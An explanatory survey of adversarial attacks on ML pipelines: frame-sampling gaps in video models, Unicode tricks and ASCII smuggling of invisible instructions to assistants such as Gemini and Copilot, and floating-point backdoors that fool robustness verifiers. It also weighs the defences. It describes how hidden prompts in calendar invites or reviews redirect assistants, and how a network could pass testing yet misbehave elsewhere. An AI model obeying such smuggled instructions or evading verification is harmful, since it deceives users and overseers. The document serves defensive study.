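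Hosseini and colleagues could not change Google's software, so they left its fixed sampling in place and inserted pictures at random positions instead. The last row of the table gives the result. For an attacker who cannot predict which frames will be sampled, random insertion is equivalent to random sampling, so this is reasonable evidence that the repair works.

The repair also adds almost no computation, though the same video may now receive slightly different labels each time, which makes errors harder to reproduce. Reading more frames at fixed positions is a worse defence. A service that read five frames per second would do five times the work, and an attacker could still control every frame it read by replacing a fifth of the video's frames.

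### Clips that fall between the sampled frames

Video-language models, which answer questions about a video in text, also read a limited number of frames. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models overlook harmful scenes that a person would see clearly. They added violence, crime or pornography to 200 ordinary videos in three ways: replacing four seconds at a random point with a harmful clip, playing the clip in a corner at a fifth of the picture's width and height, and laying the clip over the entire video at 50% opacity.

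The researchers then asked each model directly whether the video contained that kind of content. The table gives the percentage of altered videos for which the model answered no:

| Model | Four-second clip | Corner picture | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100 | 71 | 100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93 | 79 | 76 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97 | 99 | 93 |
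| ShareGPT4Video | 98 | 98 | 95 |

Cao and colleagues give the example of a model that reads 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video. The frames are eight seconds apart, so the model can miss a four-second clip that falls between two of them.

A clip placed at random does not always land there, however. If the sampled frames are d seconds apart and the clip lasts t seconds, with t less than d, the chance that the model receives no frame of it is roughly

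1 − t/d.

In the example this is 1 − 4/8, so skipped frames alone would explain an omission rate of about 50%, but the measured rates were 93% or more. A model that read 16 frames and missed 93% of the clips would also have missed about 86% of the clips from which it received a frame. The overlay results also suggest that skipped frames are not the only cause, because every frame contained the harmful scene and the models still missed it in at least 76% of the videos.

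So a large part of the failure lies in the models. Cao and colleagues think the language part of these systems gives too little weight to what the visual part has detected. When they tested LLaVA-Video-7B's visual component alone, it recognised harmful videos considerably more often than the full model did. Both did well on harmless videos, but so would a model that tends to answer "no".

Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. When the researchers asked for details, the models named times that did not exist, such as minute 59 of a video lasting under two minutes, and often described a scene from the original footage.

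All five models date from 2024 and were small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards. The tests included no commercial product, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. But any model that samples frames at intervals, whatever its quality, doesn't process the frames it skips.

### What it costs to read more frames

A model has to read a frame every four seconds to be sure of catching a four-second clip. For a two-minute video, this means reading 31 frames instead of 16, which is manageable. For an hour-long video, it means reading 901, but Cao and colleagues describe 32 as typical for videos of that length, which gives about a 3% chance of catching the clip.

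Each frame also takes up part of the model's input. In one example, a frame produces a grid of 14×14 tokens, which the software averages down to 7×7. At 49 tokens per frame, 32 frames need 1,568 tokens and 901 frames need about 44,000. Without the averaging, the 901 frames would need about 177,000, but averaging can erase small details such as a picture in the corner.

Random sampling is much less effective here than against inserted pictures. If the model reads 16 independently chosen frames from a two-minute video, the chance of missing the clip is (1 − 4/120)¹⁶, or about 58%. This is slightly worse than even spacing, because random choices leave some long gaps. A better defense keeps the even spacing and shifts all the positions by a random amount. An attacker who knows the fixed positions can always avoid them, but a random shift reduces the chance of escape to about 50% without requiring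 the model to read more frames. An attacker who can upload the video repeatedly will still succeed before long.

Cao and colleagues suggest selecting frames relevant to the user's question but did not test this. It might work when the question mentions violence, but probably not when the user only asks for a summary. ShareGPT4Video selects key frames instead of evenly spaced ones, but it still missed 98% of the clips.

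They also suggest running a separate image model on randomly chosen frames, but warn that the extra computation may make this impractical. A small classifier that checks one frame per second would need less computation than passing all those frames to the main model, and it would not have the main model's tendency to miss content in the frames it receives. This seems the most promising option so far for content moderation, though they did not measure it.

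### Text that differs from what the screen shows

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, and Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to each character. Some characters are invisible, and others change how their neighbours appear. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, divide the attacks that exploit this into four classes:

- **Invisible characters**, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen. Inside a word, they can make the software split it into fragments that the model does not recognise.
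- **Look-alike letters** have different numbers but the same shape, like the Latin and Cyrillic "a". When the researchers replaced one letter of "paypal" in this way, Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father".
- **Reordering codes** exist so that people can mix Hebrew or Arabic with left-to-right text. They can also make characters appear in a different order from the stored one. In one test, a person would read "account 1234", but the stored digits were 4321, and a translation system wrote 4321.
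- **Deletion codes**, such as the backspace character, remove a neighbouring character from the display but leave it in the stored text.

Reordering and deletion codes resemble a scaling attack because the model receives content that differs from what a person sees. Someone reading the stored digits one by one would also read 4321. But a few invisible characters or Cyrillic letters would not mislead a careful reader, so these attacks also depend on a weakness in the model or in how its software splits up words.

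Spammers used such tricks before researchers studied them. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security team found in late 2018 that phishers were getting malicious links past Microsoft's Office 365 filters by inserting zero-width characters into the links. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced letters with visually similar ones and found that the accuracy of language systems dropped substantially, while people were barely affected.

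### Results on translation, moderation and search

Boucher and colleagues attacked five open models and three commercial services. They assumed an attacker who can submit text and see the output but knows nothing else about the system. Their program started with 32 random sets of changes to a sentence, combined the most effective ones and repeated this up to ten times. Each sentence could have up to five changes, each of which was an invisible character, a replaced letter, a reordering or a deleted character.

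For some tasks, the attacker tried to get a particular label:

| Task | Model | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | RoBERTa | 80.0% |
| Recognising names of people, places and organisations | BERT | 90.2% |
| Identifying the emotion in a sentence | DistilBERT | 79.2% |

The sentence-pair task has only three labels, and the researchers tried each of them as the target, so the attack's success rate would be 33% even against a model that answered perfectly. In the names task, the attack counted as successful if even one word received the attacker's label. Hiding the model's confidence scores from the attacker lowered the success rate in the sentence-pair task only from 80.0% to 79.6%.

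Other attacks simply made the output worse. Changes to abusive comments reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity detector by up to 75%. The detector's estimate of the probability that one insult was toxic fell from 96.8% to 8.2% after the researchers added deletion codes, although the insult would look the same to a reader. Google Translate and Microsoft's translation service also produced worse translations, and sentences altered to degrade one service's translations often degraded the other's. The researchers tried only 20 sentences on each service because of the cost.

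Invisible characters had no effect on the models that detect toxicity, names and emotions. The researchers suspect that the software that splits text into tokens discards these characters, or that the training data included them. If the first explanation is right, these systems were already protected, probably by accident.

Search engines compare the characters of a query with those of stored pages. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same words with 250 invisible characters added returned none until the researchers reported the problem. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used unusual encodings to manipulate the results of Google, Bing and an open-source search engine.

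*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible characters and look-alike letters both survived transmission over ordinary SMS and its successor RCS, and that the altered messages looked identical on Android phones and iPhones. Spammers can therefore send such messages to real recipients.

### Invisible instructions for AI assistants

The attacks by Boucher and colleagues mostly damage text that a person can read. With language models, an attacker can also add whole sentences that people can't see. Unicode has a block of invisible "tag" characters, originally meant to mark the language of a text, that copies the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. Some language models read a sentence written in these characters as normal text. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the block copies.

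A flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot assistant allowed data theft until Microsoft fixed it, according to an August 2024 news report cited in Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024).

A year later, the security firm FireTail tested six assistants. Cyber Security News reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the tag characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. In one example, a harmless-looking product review contained an invisible recommendation for a fraudulent website, and an assistant summarising the reviews included the recommendation in its summary.

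Gemini can also read a user's calendar and email. As vict0ni explains in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, an attacker can send an invitation that looks normal to the user but contains other details for the assistant to read aloud. The user and the assistant receive different versions of the same content, as in Trail of Bits' calendar theft attack. But the published examples of vict0ni's attack mislead the user without sending data anywhere.

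FireTail reported the flaw to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google replied that it would take no action. According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, Google regards the attack as social engineering rather than a security flaw, which makes users responsible for avoiding being deceived.

Google's view has some merit, because the examples do harm only if the user believes the false details or follows the link, and an attacker can also deceive an assistant with visible text. But people normally protect themselves from social engineering by looking closely at a message, which doesn't help when the characters are invisible. Three competing products were already removing the characters, so a fix was evidently feasible.

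FireTail's comparison covers a single period in 2025, and the reports do not give the number of attempts per product. The firm also sells tools that detect such attacks, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. These limitations cast little doubt on the basic finding, because anyone with access to the products could have checked it.

A filter that removes only the tag block will miss text stored in other invisible characters. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes malicious text hidden inside an emoji, so that a reviewer sees only a smiling face.

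### Removing and replacing characters

The easiest fix is to delete invisible characters before the model receives the text. This takes a single pass through the text and no retraining, and it is unusually reliable because the deleted characters cannot affect the model's output.

But some writers need these characters. The zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two letters that would otherwise merge, as *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains in its study of the same four classes of attack on source code given to GPT models. Persian spelling depends on the non-joiner. The zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, such as a family, and deleting it splits the family into separate people. Tag characters are still used in emoji to distinguish the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

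A filter can avoid most of this damage by checking the surrounding characters. It could keep a non-joiner between two Persian letters and delete it between two English ones, or keep tag characters only when they spell a known flag. Such a filter leaves an attacker almost no room to hide a sentence, but it takes more work to write and maintain than a list of banned characters.

Look-alike letters are harder to repair. Boucher and colleagues suggest replacing unusual letters with their common counterparts, but call building such a list daunting because Unicode is so large. Unicode's standard normalisation does not help with the "paypal" example because it treats the Latin and Cyrillic "a" as different letters. Replacing every Cyrillic "a" would corrupt ordinary Russian text. A safer rule is to replace letters only in words that mix alphabets, although an attacker can sometimes evade it by writing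 a whole word in look-alikes.

Software can handle reordering and deletion codes more cleanly by applying them before it passes the text to the model. It uses the same published rules as a screen, so the model receives "1234" if the reader sees "1234". This is a component fix, because it removes the difference between the two versions, and it works as long as the user's screen follows the same rules.

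Operators should save the original text before applying whichever method they choose. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that cleaning messages before logging them destroys the evidence of an attack.

### Rendering the text and reading it back

A more thorough fix is to render the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR) software, so that the model receives only what a person could have seen. Boucher and colleagues tested this on the 500 sentences they had altered for each class of attack on an English-to-French translation model. OCR stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike letters.

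OCR made translations of ordinary text worse, though, because the software sometimes misread unaltered sentences. The model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, fell by 6.2%, even though the researchers had trained the software on the exact font they used. They do not report how long the process takes, but drawing and reading every message clearly requires far more computation than deleting a few characters, and they acknowledge that it would be too much computation for some applications. The software would probably handle emoji badly too.

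The researchers also made the test sentences without the OCR step in mind. An attacker who knows about it can search for look-alike letters that the OCR software misreads. OCR would still remove invisible characters, because they don't appear in the rendered text, so the strong result for them should hold.

That assumes the OCR software is trustworthy. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a backdoor that makes an OCR system add invisible characters to its output when an image contains a certain pattern. An operator who uses OCR would still need to delete invisible characters afterwards. For an assistant whose main risk is hidden sentences, deleting invisible characters, except where they have legitimate uses, gives most of the protection at a small fraction of the cost. OCR makes more sense for moderation or fraud checks, where look-alike letters are common and an occasional misreading does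 little harm.

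## Rounding errors that break a proof of robustness

A defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail against a better one. Certified robustness therefore aims for a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a given size alters a model's answer. But such proofs usually treat the model as a function of real numbers, while computers round the result of almost every calculation. Since 2020, researchers have used this rounding to find wrong answers inside regions that software had certified as safe.

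### What a certificate guarantees

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, define a certified radius R for a classifier f and an input x by the condition

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R, then f(x′) = f(x).

A certificate is sound if this holds for every x′, with no exceptions.

The radius is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b and chooses the class by its sign. It is the distance from x to the nearest point where the sign changes, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the score is 10 and the length of w is 5, so the radius is 2 and no smaller change to x can alter the class.

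Neural networks have no such formula. Instead, a program called a verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that every input within the radius gets the same label. A complete verifier can always settle the question, given enough time. An incomplete one is faster because it overestimates how much the output can change, but it fails to certify some inputs that are safe.

### A sum that depends on the order of its terms

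A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example of what this does to addition:

10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ = 0, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 = 2020.

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart. Since 2020 is less than half of that gap, the computer rounds 10²⁰ + 2020 back to 10²⁰.

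Each layer of a network adds up many products in an order that depends on the library and the hardware. According to *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural network computations across different machines, the way software merges and schedules operations can also make results vary.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding matters both when the verifier calculates the certificate and when the network classifies the input. A repair that covers only one of these leaves the other open to attack.

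### Violations in ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. They trained one network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and another on CIFAR-10, then looked for violations in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
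2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the certified region that comes closest to getting a different label.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that image's pixels (on a scale from 0 to 1), keeping those that bring it closer to the wrong label.

The last step works because rounding makes the network's scores fluctuate under tiny changes, sometimes by enough to cross the boundary.

The researchers tested 32 images from each dataset on five PyTorch implementations of the same network operation and found violations in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest and least precise implementation had violations in 32 of its 64 cases, and the others had between 8 and 18 each. A certificate can therefore hold on one device and fail on another.

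The 26% rate does not measure how often ordinary certificates are false, because Jia and Rinard darkened the images until they barely passed verification. The incomplete verifier CROWN, whose overestimates leave some margin, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones.

Jin and colleagues instead attacked unaltered images and randomly generated inputs. For a linear classifier, they moved the input straight towards the decision boundary by the certified distance, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. For a neural network, they changed the image in small steps until its label flipped, then ran the verifier to see whether it would falsely certify exactly that distance.

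Measuring the distance also involves rounding, so the researchers used two standards. The looser one accepts the distance that ordinary software calculates, while the strict one requires an upper bound on the true distance to be within the radius.

| Certified model | Success, loose standard | Success, strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear digit classifiers (highest of 45) | 23.24% | 0.16% |
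| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, optimisation solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| The same, trained to have positive hidden weights | 60.76% | not tested |

The strict results are better evidence of a false certificate, because some attacks that meet only the loose standard may lie just outside the certified region. The neural network figures come from testing the verifier at the most difficult distance possible, so we can infer little from them about a user who checks a fixed radius such as 0.1.

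Jin and colleagues also report attack success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Rounding is probably not the main reason. Using 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100 cut the 21.11% rate to 4.79%, as one would expect if random sampling caused many of the changed answers.

### How large the violations were

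In one example from the linear digit classifiers, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, and a change of size 333.6087764918924, smaller only in the thirteenth decimal place, caused a wrong answer. An attacker who wanted a wrong answer could do almost as well with a change slightly larger than the radius, which the certificate doesn't cover.

Jin and colleagues also constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. Their settings imply a radius of more than 10¹⁶, so the relative error is still only around one part in ten trillion.

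### Networks built to deceive a verifier

An attacker who supplies the network can cause much larger violations. Zombori and colleagues built a small network around a neuron that computes

C = max(0, ωB − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷ and B is the output of an earlier neuron. When B is 1, the large terms cancel and C should be 1. If B is even slightly smaller, C is 0, so the neuron works as a switch.

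The researchers' network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. If the solver adds it before the large terms cancel, the 1 is lost to rounding, because 64-bit floating-point numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart. The verifier then concludes that the switch can never turn on. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 combinations of settings the researchers tested, with each of three solvers.

A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network, so the researchers replaced it with a chain of smaller weights in 20 or 50 successive layers. For the smallest ω they tried, 20 weights averaging about 6.5 are enough. MIPVerify still failed with all three solvers for at least 92% of these disguised networks, and for all of them when ω was larger.

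They then used the switch to add a backdoor to an existing digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. MIPVerify checked whether changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could produce an error. It found this possible for 4.38% of the test images, the same share as for the original network, although the correct figure was 100%.

Two standard attacks found errors that the proof missed, one for more than 30% of the images and the other for more than 90%. But when the researchers replaced the single pixel with a nine-pixel pattern, neither attack found the backdoor.

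In preliminary tests on other verifiers, Neurify wrongly certified all 1,000 images, nnenum 180 of 980, and RefinePoly 33 of 980. RefinePoly combines an analysis meant to account for floating-point rounding with an optimisation solver. The solver is a likely source of the errors, but the tests did not establish this.

A switch can also depend on the machine it runs on. The sum 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. A network could use this sum to behave well on the computer where an authority tests it and badly on a cheaper device. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not rule out the harmful behaviour, which occurs only with rounding.

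### The same certifier on natural and altered networks

Murray tested whether a cautious certifier leaves enough slack to absorb the rounding. The certifier, from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), calculates with exact fractions, and its developers proved the program itself correct. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change. If m is the gap between the winning class and a competitor, the certifier accepts a radius ε when

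m > L · ε

for every competitor. With a gap of 3 and a limit of 5 per unit of change, it would certify a radius of 0.3, because 3 is greater than 1.5.

For three ordinary networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so it can't record differences this small. At the radii normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among 8-bit images found no violations. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii of the false certificates rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. The largest of these equals a change of more than two brightness levels in a single pixel.

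Murray then altered the networks. For the digit classifier, he added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the combined effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding the large number rounds away finer differences, and subtracting it later doesn't restore them. The altered classifier still got 98.33% of the test images right, down from 98.40%.

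| Altered network | Radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These figures are minimums because the search could miss violations. Here the attacker doesn't need pixel values that fall between two brightness levels, because both images in each pair are ordinary 8-bit images.

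### Safety margins and small changes to the weights

The simplest fix is to leave a safety margin, for example by certifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999. This would cover most of the tiny errors in ordinary networks, but Jia and Rinard stress that it guarantees nothing. Nobody knows in advance how large the margin has to be, and someone who builds the network can make its errors exceed any fixed margin. In the backdoored digit classifier, a change of just over 0.05 to one pixel was enough, so the margin would have had to remove about half of the certified radius, and the attacker could then have chosen a fainter trigger.

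Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. This has little effect on ordinary networks, and the digit classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. In the backdoored network, the two huge terms no longer cancel exactly, which permanently disables the backdoor about half the time. In one case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images.

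This adds almost no overhead but, like an input filter, it leaves the underlying fault in place. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

### Interval arithmetic with sound rounding

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. The software rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value stays between them. With three decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius.

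Jin and colleagues applied this to their random linear classifiers, and the attack's success rate fell to 0% under both standards. They did not test it on neural networks. The method takes more computation, since multiplying two intervals requires four products instead of one.

It guarantees that rounding in the certifier does not inflate the radius, but by itself it does not cover rounding in the network. This gap matters because Murray's counterexamples defeated a certifier that used exact fractions and made no rounding errors.

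### Adding the network's rounding to the proof

Murray's own repair covers both places. It calculates an upper limit E₁ on the rounding error in the score gap at the original input, and another limit E₂ that applies to every input within the radius. The certifier then requires

m > L · ε + E₁ + E₂.

The limits hold for any order of addition within a layer's weighted sums, so the operator does not need to know which order the hardware uses. The new certifier rejected every false certificate in Murray's collection. It certified no images on the altered networks at the usual radii. Many of the rejected images may have been safe, but refusing to certify a network with such large rounding errors is reasonable.

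For ordinary networks, the price is that fewer images receive a certificate. An operator can recover some of them before deployment by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit results differ. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified:

| Task | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
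| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST (62 kinds of character) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the error limits grow with the overall size of the input, while the certified change is very small. The EMNIST network, which has the same architecture, loses only about one percentage point.

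The method checks an input in a few milliseconds, but it covers only simple networks with fully connected layers. It certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where Murray found the largest natural errors. The machine-checked proof covers the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

### Verifying the program that runs

A verifier could also analyse the deployed program itself, with every rounding step in its actual order. This would give the strongest guarantee, but only for that program on that kind of hardware, and a library update could invalidate it. As Zombori and colleagues note, parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a huge number of orders, and the proof would have to cover them all. Fixing the order avoids this problem but, according to *TAO*, slows the computation and takes engineering work.

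Existing tools are not ready for the task. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to use general software verifiers on neural network code had mixed results. It also shows that the 32-bit version of SoftSign, a function some networks use inside their layers, sometimes decreases as its input grows, although the mathematical function never does.

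Jia and Rinard describe a way to avoid the problem by restricting the network to values on a coarse grid. If the spacing is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding to the nearest grid point removes the error. Verifiers can then give exact answers, as they already do for networks whose weights and activations take only two values. However, this restriction makes the network less flexible, and in 2020 researchers knew much less about training such networks to be robust.

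### Whether the violations matter in practice

The objection that natural violations are tiny is largely right for someone who trains a network and certifies it at an ordinary radius. Murray's search found none that would matter, and excluding them sacrifices a lot of coverage on CIFAR-10 for little benefit. The certified changes are also small. A radius of 0.3 on an MNIST digit allows a change of fewer than three brightness levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly. An attacker would usually do better to make a slightly larger change than the certificate covers.

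The objection fails when users trust someone else's network because of its certificate. The supplier can then choose weights that make the rounding errors as large as needed, and a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish such a network from one that has not been manipulated. Its threat model is too narrow because it covers manipulated inputs but not manipulated networks. This danger was hypothetical in 2022, when Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system that used certified robustness. It would become real if regulators or customers began to accept certificates as evidence of safety.

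Even a sound robustness certificate covers only the input the network receives after preprocessing. If a vulnerable image scaler turns a picture of a sheep into a picture of a wolf, the verifier can correctly certify that the label "wolf" is robust.

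## The case for patching and the case for defending

Researchers who agree on how these attacks work have recommended different responses. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues urged developers to fix the scaler and considered detection alone insufficient. In 2023, two of them co-wrote a comparison of detectors. Trail of Bits relied most on limiting what an assistant can do once an attack succeeds. The recommendations differ partly because they suit different systems, and partly because researchers make different guesses about how many such flaws remain undiscovered.

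### Repairing a component that people understand

Quiring and colleagues call their result a "rare success" for defences in adversarial machine learning, and they attribute it to the simplicity of image scaling. A scaler computes weighted sums with fixed weights, so a researcher can work out which pixels matter and how much an attacker must visibly change the image. Nobody can do this for a large network with millions of learned weights. The evidence for a model's defence is therefore usually that the attacks tried so far have failed, and a better attack can still succeed.

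Developers can apply the same analysis to a scaler that nobody has studied. If a thumbnail routine combines three pixels in each direction and shrinks images by a factor of six, it reads at most (3/6)², or 25%, of the pixels. Developers can tell from this figure that the routine is unsafe, without building an attack.

The researchers were optimistic that a similar analysis would stop attacks on other kinds of preprocessing. This seems right if a preprocessing step has a fault, as when video software always reads the first frame of each second. But the analysis doesn't help with a picture whose hidden letters survive correct scaling, because the scaling has no fault.

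Area scaling provably stops the attack, but it is slower and can be wrong for a particular system. Quiring and colleagues warn that weighting pixels equally can blur structure the model needs, so they recommend area scaling only where the blur does not affect later analysis.

### Filtering when the component has to stay

Operators who cannot change the scaler, for example because it runs on already installed cameras, can still put a filter in front of it. A detector also reveals that someone is attacking, which a repair does not. A bank that received 50 attack images from one account would want to know, since the same person may be trying other attacks.

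Quiring and colleagues object that a system that only detects attacks must still handle the images it rejects. A car approaching a road sign can't request another upload the way a photo-sharing site can.

False alarms make this worse when attacks are rare. In the earlier example with 140 poisoned images among 100,000, about nine in ten flagged images were harmless. If a service had a similar share of attacks among its uploads, automatically rejecting every flagged image would annoy many honest users. The alerts could still be quite useful to an analyst who sorts them by sender.

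The median filter from 2020 cleans each image and passes it on, so it rejects none. Its developers recommend it to operators who must keep a vulnerable scaler, although a later attack on the scaler and classifier together partly overcame it.

### Containment when nobody knows the flaw

Fixing a component requires knowing the flaw, and filtering usually does too. In the past decade, researchers have found exploitable behaviour in scaling, transparency, frame sampling, text encoding and rounding, and the list is probably incomplete. Containment does not depend on knowing how the deception works. An assistant that cannot send email cannot leak a calendar by email, even if the instruction to do so arrives through an unknown trick.

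Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) describe Google's principles for AI agents in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. Agents should have clearly defined human controllers and limited powers, and people should be able to observe what the agents plan and do.

When the answer itself does the harm, only a check by a person or a second system can contain an error. Limits also make an assistant less useful, which gives users a reason to switch the limits off.

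### What the attacker would do instead

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, asks researchers who study an attack for security reasons to give at least one realistic example involving a system that plausibly has motivated attackers. Considering real attackers also means asking what they would do after a repair. If they could get the same result just as easily by another route, the repair has not reduced the risk.

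In the 2021 test on Tencent's service, at the query prices and success rates given earlier, the attack that exploited the scaler cost $2.28 per success and the ordinary attack cost $5.41. An ordinary attack gains little from a weak scaler, so an attacker would still pay roughly $5.41 after a repair. The repair would therefore add about $3 to the price of each success, which would deter hardly anyone who wanted a wrong label.

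Repairing the scaler helps much more against an attacker who wants to deliver a whole hidden picture. One scaling attack works on every model behind the same scaler. After the repair, the attacker has to search for an adversarial example, which may stop working when the operator updates the model.

For an AI assistant, repairing the scaler may achieve little by itself, because the attacker can put the same instruction in an email or a calendar invitation, possibly with no extra effort. This argument is more useful for deciding which route to close first than for deciding whether to close any, since closing any one route looks pointless while another is open.

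### Whether adversarial examples are bugs

How long the patching continues depends partly on why adversarial examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes them to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the right label well but are easy to disturb and make no sense to people.

Suppose a faint texture appears in 90% of a collection's cat photographs and 10% of its dog photographs. If the collection has equal numbers of each, a model that looks only at this texture is right 90% of the time, so training rewards relying on it. An attacker can then make the model classify a dog as a cat by adding the texture to the dog's picture. The model has learned a real pattern in the photographs, so making it ignore the texture may lower its accuracy.

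*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) finds the evidence for such features convincing. What models learn from adversarial examples helps them label new, natural images, so the patterns cannot just be quirks of one training set. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different design and different training data. People can apparently recognise some of these patterns too. Volunteers who guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image did well above chance for most images.

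Nakkiran replied in *Distill* in 2019 with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. The two positions are compatible if some adversarial examples come from useful patterns and others from errors peculiar to one model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

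If Ilyas and colleagues are right, developers should not expect to patch adversarial examples away, because the weakness comes from information the model uses to make correct predictions. If the examples are bugs, better training might remove them without reducing accuracy, though nobody can point to a faulty line of code. Scaling attacks would work against even a perfect model, so they don't depend on which view is right. A team can therefore finish repairing a scaler, but it can't expect to harden the model behind it as completely.

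### What companies reward as a security bug

Many companies pay outside researchers to report flaws, and their rules show which flaws they feel obliged to fix. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes a vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a useful feature and calls for protections around it. This is close to the distinction between patching and defending. Under these rules, a scaler that ignores 96% of the pixels could count as a vulnerability or an abuse risk.

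Google moved its AI-related rewards into a separate programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injection is outside the programme's scope. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two prompt injections that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Google probably excludes injections that only change what the model says. According to SecurityWeek, reporting a bug that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data in a major product earns up to $20,000, and reporting one that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000.

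Microsoft also judges an attack by its consequences. It rates both prompt injection and "input perturbation", its term for adversarial examples, as critical if they let an attacker steal another user's data or use that user's privileges without the user doing anything. If the user has to act first, the rating drops to "important". The calendar theft through Gemini CLI required the user to upload an image, so it would probably have been rated "important".

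Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $4,000 for a complete report of such an attack and $20,000 for a code injection of the same severity. It normally pays nothing for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, or for flaws already known to the security community. A researcher who reported only that Copilot used a weak scaler might be refused payment for both reasons.

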